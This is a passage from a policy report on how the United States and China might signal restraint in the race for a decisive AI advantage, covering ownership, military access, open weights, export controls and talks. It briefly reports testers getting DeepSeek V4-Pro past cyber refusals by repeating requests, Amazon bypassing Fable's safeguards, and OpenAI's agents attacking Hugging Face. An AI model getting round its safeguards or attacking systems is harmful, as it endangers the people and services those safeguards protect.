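American AI looks more civilian than the nuclear programme ever did because it is privately owned and commercially funded. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were very small compared with the companies' other income. But other links between technology companies and the military have grown. In June 2025 the US Army appointed four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels. That December the Pentagon launched a website, GenAI.mil, to give its roughly three million staff access to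 commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how much a private owner of frontier AI could refuse the military. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to label Anthropic a military supply-chain risk or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic still refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon applied the label, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, though an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

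A Chinese analyst could find this mildly reassuring, because a company refused the Pentagon and the government punished it as a supplier without seizing its models. But the government threatened to use its requisition power and found another supplier almost at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four developers has a 70 per cent chance of refusing some extreme request, independently of the others. All four would refuse only 24 per cent of the time, so the Pentagon would usually find a willing supplier. Moreover, the dispute was about how the armed forces use AI, so Anthropic could have won on both points while the United States kept pursuing a decisive advantage.

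In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. It recommended long-term government contracts for AI companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The companies could have stayed private while the state provided much of their funding and directed much of their work. The closest existing programme, the Genesis Mission, belongs to the Department of Energy, a civilian department that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories.

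On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the force as a task force, despite its military-sounding name, and reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technologist.

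So far the force has not visibly changed any of the five parts of control. Its leadership and stated purpose are less reassuring. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express reports. A government that wanted to emphasize civilian control would probably not have put its chief of intelligence in charge. A rival should learn more from the force's report, particularly if it recommends giving the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon early access to new models or a role in setting research goals.

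Other officials have blurred the line between companies and the state. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a senior minister treats private laboratories as part of national defence, Beijing has little reason to treat them as anything else. On 30 September, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The command would be a large military customer for AI, but buying AI is different from directing frontier research.

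### Military-civil fusion in China

China openly rejects a firm separation between civilian and military technology. Its policy of military-civil fusion encourages the two sectors to share research, staff and equipment. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. American officials often cite the policy as proof that Chinese AI companies serve the military.

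Procurement records are more mixed. Researchers at CSET examined almost 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were among the biggest winners, but about three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies with no declared state ownership. The Chinese military buys AI from private firms, as the Pentagon does. The records do not show that the military tells those firms what to research, but the most sensitive contracts probably never appear in public notices.

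Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen of the army's tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the army, because it publishes its models' weights and the army can run them without the company's permission. An American analyst would have more reason to worry if the army began receiving DeepSeek models that nobody else had, or if officers joined the company's research staff.

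China also lacks a public test like the Anthropic dispute. A Chinese company that objected to military use would be unlikely to win in court, and outsiders might never hear about it. Private ownership is therefore weaker evidence in China than in the United States, even if a particular company does choose its own research.

### The November 2026 understanding on military decisions

After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Bessent gave two versions of the agreement on military AI in one interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, which AsiaOne also quotes, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions by itself.

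Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. It includes only Xi's call to keep AI under human control, and presents this as his own remark, not as part of what the two sides agreed. He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), so Beijing may just have been repeating its usual position.

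No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*. HuffPost Greece reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

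Two years earlier, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on something narrower but clearer, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). The agreement is clearer because "nuclear weapons" needs much less interpretation than "major military operation".

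Even a precise and verified version of the 2026 understanding would not limit the pursuit of an advantage. A state racing for one could still have its AI plan a disarming strike and then ask a general to approve the plan. Frudd reports that Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead".

The understanding could still make accidental war less likely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. Unofficial talks could help define those limits. American and Chinese participants in one such dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, wrote jointly about the subject in *Steps toward AI governance in the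 military domain*.

### Opening secret programmes to Congress

Even if a rival accepts that companies run the visible laboratories, it may still fear a secret military project. Patell and Guest look at America's Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's strictest security arrangements for weapons and other sensitive work. New weapons designed with AI would probably fall under these programs.

Congress normally receives reports on these programmes. But the defence secretary can give a programme "waived" status, which allows the secretary to leave some information out of the reports and share it only with the leaders of the relevant committees and a few of their staff. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon bar waived status for any programme derived from AI, or that Congress forbid it by law for certain kinds of weapon. They also suggest that the Pentagon promise to use such weapons only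 in response to aggression, and include its policy chief, who helps oversee the programmes, in talks with rivals.

The rules on covert action have similar gaps. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress. He can also delay notice, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to the use of force.

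The wording of such reforms matters because older definitions were written for wars fought by people. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. As Patell and Guest point out, an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and finish in a day.

Wider reporting to Congress gives more people the chance to object or leak, which would make it harder for a government to prepare a surprise bid for dominance. A rival would see the new reporting rule but not the secret briefings, so it would have to trust that members of Congress were hearing the truth and would object to such a bid, though some might well approve of it.

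The reform could also backfire by leading rivals to expect new AI weapons. Patell and Guest warn that this might even contribute to a preventive war. They think the benefits probably outweigh the risk, because the rules would give rivals little reason to expect a decisive weapon rather than an ordinary new one. Congress could reduce the risk by ending waived status for every secret programme, so that the change did not single out AI.

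### When the civilian and military models are the same

The main objection to treating civilian control as evidence of restraint is that the same frontier models can serve civilian and military users, so civilian ownership may not hold back a state seeking a decisive advantage at all. It may even help that state, since the companies attract researchers who would not work for an army.

The objection is right about the models, but changes in tasking and access still leave evidence, such as training tasks that no commercial customer would ask for. They also involve people who might talk and contracts that might become public. A rival should therefore watch tasking and access more closely than ownership.

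These traces are incomplete, which limits how far their absence can reassure. Suppose that half of racing states, but only 10 per cent of restrained ones, give their armed forces the newest models six months before anyone else. A rival that starts with a 40 per cent belief that the other state is racing, and could be sure that no such early access existed, should lower its estimate to 27 per cent. If it would notice early access only half the time, seeing none should lower the estimate only to about 34 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

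A government could signal restraint by promising that its armed forces would not get any frontier model before paying customers did. A state racing for a decisive advantage would find this promise harder to accept than private ownership, because it would lose the months in which it could turn a new model into weapons unopposed. The promise would need an exception for government safety testers, who should see dangerous models before release, but a racing state could use those testers to pass models to the military. The promise would also do nothing about models that a company uses only for its own research. Resident evaluators could check who was using unreleased models at declared companies, if their agreement with the company covered government users.

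| Signal | Observability | Cost to a racing state | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or civilian ownership | High | Low | High, or medium if a takeover needs a vote in the legislature |
| Civilian tasking, with resident evaluators | Medium at declared companies | Medium | High |
| No early access for the armed forces | Low, or medium with evaluators | Medium | High |
| The November 2026 understanding | Low | Low | High |
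| No waived status for secret programmes | Low | Low | High as Pentagon policy, medium in law |

Private ownership scores well only on observability. Frontier AI in the United States is already privately owned, so pointing to that again gives Beijing no new information. A promise about access would, and Congress could make it harder to undo by putting it in law and requiring the Pentagon to tell the evaluators before any exception took effect.

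## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, lets anyone with enough compute run and alter the model, including a rival government. This goes further than a government promise that its armed forces won't get new models before paying customers do, since those models would still belong to one country. A decisive strategic advantage requires something close to a monopoly, because a state cannot easily dominate rivals that have equally good AI. A state racing for that advantage should be unwilling to let others copy its best models, because doing so would give up the monopoly.

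This argument works only if the state releases its best models before its lead becomes decisive and keeps releasing them. Its rivals also need enough chips to run the models.

### What developers release

American developers mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through servers the developer controls. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 141 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. Meta used to publish the weights of its main models, the Llama series, but it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, Hindustan Times reported. Companies made these decisions, so they are weak evidence of what the US government wants.

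Chinese developers release more of their best models openly. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all published the weights of leading models in 2026. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China apparently shares its best models with everyone. Alibaba is a partial exception because it offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service, but Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than that model on Epoch AI's index.

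Webster describes mostly commercial motives for open release. It brings Chinese start-ups attention, investors and staff, and it undercuts the high prices of American companies. The start-ups also have too few chips to serve every user themselves. A Chinese government racing for a decisive advantage would have the same reasons to allow open release as a restrained one.

The French company Mistral also publishes capable models, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Its releases make it slightly harder for anyone to achieve a monopoly, but they are not evidence of American or Chinese aims.

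### How far open models lag

Epoch AI found that the best open model was, on average, four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that some private testers may have used poorly hosted copies of the open models.

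The lag for cyber-attack skills is similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched four-month-old closed models on short tasks and a model almost seven months old on simulated attacks across whole networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

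The lag also varies by skill. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third among all model families on several broad tests in July. But in a joint British and American evaluation, it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These figures mostly compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, so they measure how long Chinese developers take to catch up, not how long any state waits before sharing its best work. The United States would give up much more by publishing its leading model than China does by publishing one that is months behind it, because China has no monopoly to lose.

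### When a four-month lag matters

Suppose a state finishes a model on 1 January, keeps improving it in private, and publishes the January version on 1 May. The table shows how far its private work is ahead of the January model, in months of progress at the 2026 speed.

| Date | 2026 speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January: the state finishes the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
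| 1 February | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 March | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 April | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 May: the state publishes the January model | 4 | 8 | 40 |

Suppose also that a lead becomes decisive at 24 months (an invented figure) of ordinary progress. At the first two speeds, a state that always publishes after four months never comes close to that lead. At ten times the 2026 speed, its lead passes 24 months in mid-March, about seven weeks before it publishes anything. Even after publishing on 1 May, it is 40 months ahead of a rival that has only the published model.

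The lead becomes decisive once progress is six times as fast as in 2026 if the delay is four months, or about 3.4 times as fast if it is seven months. Rivals also do their own research, so the real gap would usually be smaller. A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. If it takes years to turn a new model into a working missile defence, for example, rivals with a four-month-old copy have time to develop countermeasures.

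### Who can run the copies

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 35 chips. These would cost roughly $1.1 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

China could easily run an American model of this size. But the United States has about seven times as much compute, a lead that chip controls help to preserve, so it could run about seven times as many copies. This matters most if the copies are doing AI research. Publishing the weights also does not reveal the training data or methods, so a rival would get the current model without learning how to build the next one.

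### A permanent release and a temporary policy

AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. This makes open release harder to undo than any other signal discussed so far. But the state can still withhold its next model, and rivals may not notice until an expected release fails to appear. If AI progress is ten times as fast as in 2026, a model published six months ago is as outdated as a five-year-old model would be at the 2026 pace.

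China has considered such a change. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Moonshot still announced Kimi K3 about a week after that report and later published its weights. Beijing has the power to stop any Chinese company from releasing a model, so Webster infers that it did not see this release as an unacceptable risk.

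Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that Beijing may instead settle on "tiered governance", which would balance openness against the risks of different models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support for open models might not last.

If China did close its best models, an American analyst should not assume that it had started racing, because a restrained government might also close them if it feared their use in cyber-attacks. As with civilian control, the analyst would learn more by asking who still had access to them.

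### How the two governments describe openness

Neither the American nor the Chinese government presents open release as giving up an advantage. The American AI action plan of July 2025 leaves the decision to release a model to the developer, but it supports open models partly because they could become global standards, which it says gives them "geostrategic value". It calls for those standards to rest on American values. A Chinese reader could reasonably see this as a plan to extend American influence.

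In a 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and AI cooperation centres with five regional organisations and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He did not promise that China would publish its best models, and he also called for AI to be "secure and controllable". Webster traces the wording about open source to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

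Each side also tends to read the other's policy as a bid for influence or control. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that some Americans fear Silicon Valley will come to depend on cheap Chinese AI that critics accuse of copying American models. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

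Chinese state media accuse the United States of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain", according to Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. The Chinese scholar Xiao makes the milder complaint in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. These are only public statements, but there is little sign that either government sees the other's open models as evidence of restraint.

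### The suspension of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States sent the opposite signal. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers. Gold (2026) explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards, which the government said gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar weaknesses.

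On 26 June, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future model releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

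A restrained government might have issued the same order to prevent cyber-attacks, and the quick reversal suggests that Washington did not mean to keep the models for itself permanently. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, so the order changed more for America's allies than for China. But it excluded people by nationality rather than by the risk they posed, and it showed how suddenly Washington could cut off foreign users. A rival would have good reason to put little trust in any promise of access through American servers.

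### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In a close parallel from the Cold War, President Reagan promised to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. He had announced the research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, and Soviet leaders feared that it would become a shield for an American first strike. Reagan made the promise repeatedly, and at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered to put it in a treaty.

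At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that he could not take the American offer to share missile-defence technology seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. The summit ended without an agreement, mainly because Reagan refused to confine the missile-defence programme to the laboratory for ten years.

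Reagan seems to have been sincere, though many of his officials disliked the idea. Gorbachev still had good reasons to doubt him. The shield did not exist yet, so Gorbachev had nothing to test, and a later president could have broken the promise. American export policy also contradicted the offer.

Publishing a finished AI model is a stronger signal than promising to share one, because the rival already has the model. But if Washington promised to share future models while restricting the chips needed to run them, Beijing could answer much as Gorbachev did.

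### Arming everyone else

Open release gives a model to criminals and hostile groups as well as to the rival state. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks, but AISI's testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without needing to remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

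Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also includes the counterargument that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Defenders could be at a greater disadvantage against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix.

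These dangers make open release a less informative signal. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10 to a restrained state and 25 to a racing one. Suppose that either state would lose 8 from misuse, and that a racing state in the lead would lose another 20 by giving up its monopoly. The restrained state publishes, but the racing leader does not, because it would lose 28 in total. If the loss from misuse is 12, neither publishes, so the rival learns nothing from a refusal. A racing state that is behind has no monopoly to lose, so it publishes in both cases and is mistaken for a restrained one.

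### Staged release and access for governments

A state could reduce the danger by sharing its models in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model based on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Security teams might get a model first, then vetted companies, and finally the public. For this to signal restraint, the state would need to set a deadline for public release in advance. Otherwise, a state racing for an advantage could declare every capable model too dangerous to publish.

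A state could instead give the weights only to the rival government. This would break the monopoly without deliberately arming criminals, though someone might steal the copy. It would also help the rival's armed forces and spies, which a restrained state might find unacceptable. Giving the rival access through the state's own servers would be safer for the state, but the state could cut off that access instantly and watch what the rival did with the model.

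| Signal | Observability | Cost to a racing state | Reversibility of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing older or weaker models | High | Low | High |
| Publishing each best model when it is finished | High for the release, low for whether a better model exists | High for a leader, low for a state that is behind | High |
| Publishing after a fixed delay | Medium with resident evaluators | Medium, or low if progress is very fast | High, or medium if the delay is in law |
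| Giving weights to the rival government | Medium with resident evaluators | High for a leader | High |
| Giving the rival access through the sender's servers | High for access, low for whether a better model exists | Low | High |

A rival can download a published model and test it for itself, which no other signal in this report allows. But it cannot tell from the download whether the sender has kept a better model. Resident evaluators could check for this at declared companies by comparing the published model with the internal ones.

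The right delay is hard to set. Six months would give defenders time to prepare and, at the 2026 pace of progress, would leave the sender only a modest lead. If AI research accelerated sharply, the sender would have to publish much sooner to reassure its rival, just when new models might be most dangerous to release.

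## Putting signals together and deciding who moves first

No candidate scores well on all three tests. The table collects the ratings from the earlier sections, which are all rough judgements. A low rating is good for reversibility.

| Signal | Observability | Cost to a racing state | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements, including the November understanding on military AI | Low: nobody can check an intention | Low: a racing state can say the same | High: a new statement is enough |
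| Publishing state funding, shareholdings and orders | Medium at best: company accounts confirm only part | Low: secret spending can stay out | High: publication can stop |
| An end-point for chip controls | High: the rules are public | Low: the state can renew them | High, or medium in a statute |
| A fixed chip gap, or licences for civilian users | High: buyers know what they get | Medium: the rival gets better chips | High for future sales, low for delivered chips |
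| Chip relief in exchange for verified limits | Medium: the limits need inspectors | Medium: small batches cost less | Medium if relief comes in stages |
| Disclosure of compute | Medium: hidden sites may escape notice | Low: building continues | High: publication can stop |
| A one-sided cap on compute growth | Medium: hidden sites again | High, unless the state expects to win within a year or so | Medium if stored chips and empty halls count |
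| An equal cap | Medium, for the same reason | Low for the leader, whose lead survives | Medium, on the same condition |
| Chips held abroad as a bond | Medium: the rival must trust the host | Medium: the state risks the chips but can still use them | Low, unless the owner retakes them by force |
| A company's safety pause | Low: outsiders rely on its account | Low: a racing state also wants safe models | High: training restarts in days |
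| A six-month national pause, inspected | Medium at declared sites | Medium: research and building continue | High: the chips stay in place |
| National pacing, inspected | Medium for the size of runs, low for whether they are slower than planned | Low to medium: the original pace is unknown | High: the chips stay in place |
| A conditional pause | As for a pause, once both accept | Low before acceptance, medium afterwards | High |
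| A ceiling or speed limit on automated research, inspected | Medium at declared companies | High if research compounds | High: a developer can lift it in hours |
| A ban on unaided successors, or notice at a threshold | Medium at declared companies | Low: today's research can go on | High |
| Private or civilian ownership | High: company filings show it | Low: a state can use models it does not own | High, or medium if a takeover needs a vote |
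| No early military access to new models | Low, or medium with evaluators | Medium: the state loses months of weapons work | High: an order is enough |
| No waived status for secret programmes | Low: the briefings stay secret | Low: Congress may approve | High as policy, medium in law |
| Publishing each best model, or giving it to the rival | High if published, medium if shared, low for whether a better model exists | High for a leader, low for a laggard | High: the next model can stay closed |
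| Publishing after a fixed delay | Medium with evaluators | Medium, or low if progress is very fast | High, or medium in law |
| Access through the sender's servers | High for access | Low: the sender keeps control | High: the sender can cut it off |

Only the one-sided cap, the inspected research limit, and giving up the best models would seriously set back a leader that was racing. A developer could lift the research limit within hours, and it could give up its best models now but keep the next one closed, so the one-sided cap is the best single candidate. But nobody can check the cap without an agreed starting count.

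### Signals that support each other

Disclosure supplies that count, and later declarations show whether growth stays within the cap. A hardware cap and a limit on automated research work better together, because a state bound only by the cap could still improve its algorithms, and one bound only by the research limit could still buy more chips. The same resident evaluators can check a training pause, count research agents, see whether the armed forces get models early, and compare published models with internal ones.

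Extra signals add little if a racing state can evade them all in the same way. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state is racing, and that 90 per cent of restrained states but only 30 per cent of racing ones would accept each of three limits. If the acceptances were independent, seeing all three would cut the rival's estimate to about 2 per cent. But if one hidden data centre lets a racing state evade all three limits, the same 30 per cent of racing states would accept the whole package, and the estimate would fall only to about 18 per cent, as it would after a single limit. Officials should therefore combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as chip counts and staff interviews.

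### Signals that undercut each other

A training pause loses much of its value if chip controls tighten at the same time, because the rival cannot use the pause to catch up. The timing of new restrictions also matters. In September, Xiao, a Tsinghua University scholar, advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Washington released its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, responded that the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the damage (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

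The same act can also both help and hurt a state's case. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, inspectors would have fewer foreign sites to count under an American cap. But at the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for super intelligence. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

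### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the best-known scheme for sequencing such signals in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side takes a small step without waiting for a bargain, invites the other to reply, and takes larger steps as replies arrive. Osgood attached several conditions:

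- The government announces the overall plan first, and then each step with its date.
- It carries out each step on time, even if the rival has promised nothing.
- It invites a reply but lets the rival choose what kind.
- The rival can check every step.
- The government keeps enough strength to defend itself, and resists any attempt to exploit a step without abandoning the plan.
- It continues for a while without a reply, but takes bigger risks only after the rival has answered.

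President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month and signed the partial test ban in August. The case is encouraging but not conclusive. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, so it gave up little by making the pledge, and the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both sides.

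With AI, other states could not check many of the easiest steps, including most promises about military use, so those steps don't qualify. Waiting is also riskier than it was for Kennedy, because a government that held back frontier AI while it waited months for an answer might permanently lose its lead.

People who favour gradual steps accept that risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and adding red lines and release restrictions only after trust has recovered somewhat. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that mutual self-interest is enough, even without trust. It also warns that key groups may not take slowing down seriously until one of the governments says it is at least possible. This suggests announcing the ambitious later steps at the start, as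 Osgood advised, even if the first step is small.

### Leader first, laggard first, or both together

The state that is ahead can move first at less risk than the state that is behind. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and pauses for three. If China does not also pause, the American lead shrinks by at most three months, to nine, and Washington learns something about how China responds to restraint. If China paused for three months and the United States did not, China would fall fifteen months behind without having given up anything Washington feared. Freeman notes that successful reassurance often starts with the stronger side, and that in tense periods China has preferred to react to American initiatives.

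President George H. W. Bush moved first in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. Neither side had inspectors, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

Trump draws the opposite conclusion from an American lead. In September he put the lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His adviser David Sacks said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues more fully in NIPP (2026) that China knows it is behind and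 gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. It also objects that limits based on counting suit weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology in which the contest is over chips, factories and talent. These are good reasons to reject an open-ended American halt, but they have less force against a short step with an expiry date. Sacks's complaint about verification is a reason to make inspection the first request to China.

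Inspection is also the most useful signal a lagging state can offer. A Chinese training limit or open release reveals little about China's intentions, because China has no lead to give up. But letting inspectors into its little-known data centres would hurt China more if it had a secret programme than if it did not.

Simultaneous steps leave neither side exposed, but they take longer to negotiate, and equal limits preserve the leader's advantage. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warns that "arms control" language could lock in existing technological gaps. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Unequal steps on the same day might avoid this. Each side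 could give the other what it most lacks, with the United States limiting growth while China opens sites.

### Resilience instead of limits

Three recent proposals try to make the AI competition safer without slowing it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its data centres and wider society to survive attacks and accidents. Mazarr compares this with the Cold War, when, in his view, peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

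Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience above all, but add capabilities to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. It is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, while Mazarr's argument depends more on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly.

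The think tank CSIS has a narrower proposal. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan worry that an AI model might misjudge an adversary's intentions or recommend coercion with too much confidence. They want leaders to be able to find out whether an apparent signal came from official policy, a machine's error or someone's manipulation.

None of the three would show that a state is not seeking a decisive strategic advantage, since a racing state could adopt all of them. Resilience could also alarm a rival. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would make a declaration of compute harder to check. A well-defended American programme would also prevent China from using sabotage as a last resort. Resilience reassures most when both sides have it, because China would have less reason to attack early if it expected to survive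 an American bid for dominance. A government could reduce the conflict between resilience and disclosure by protecting declared sites and keeping their total visible to inspectors.

### The channels that exist

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, two years after the last round. At their September summit in Washington, they established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026). The fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China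 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

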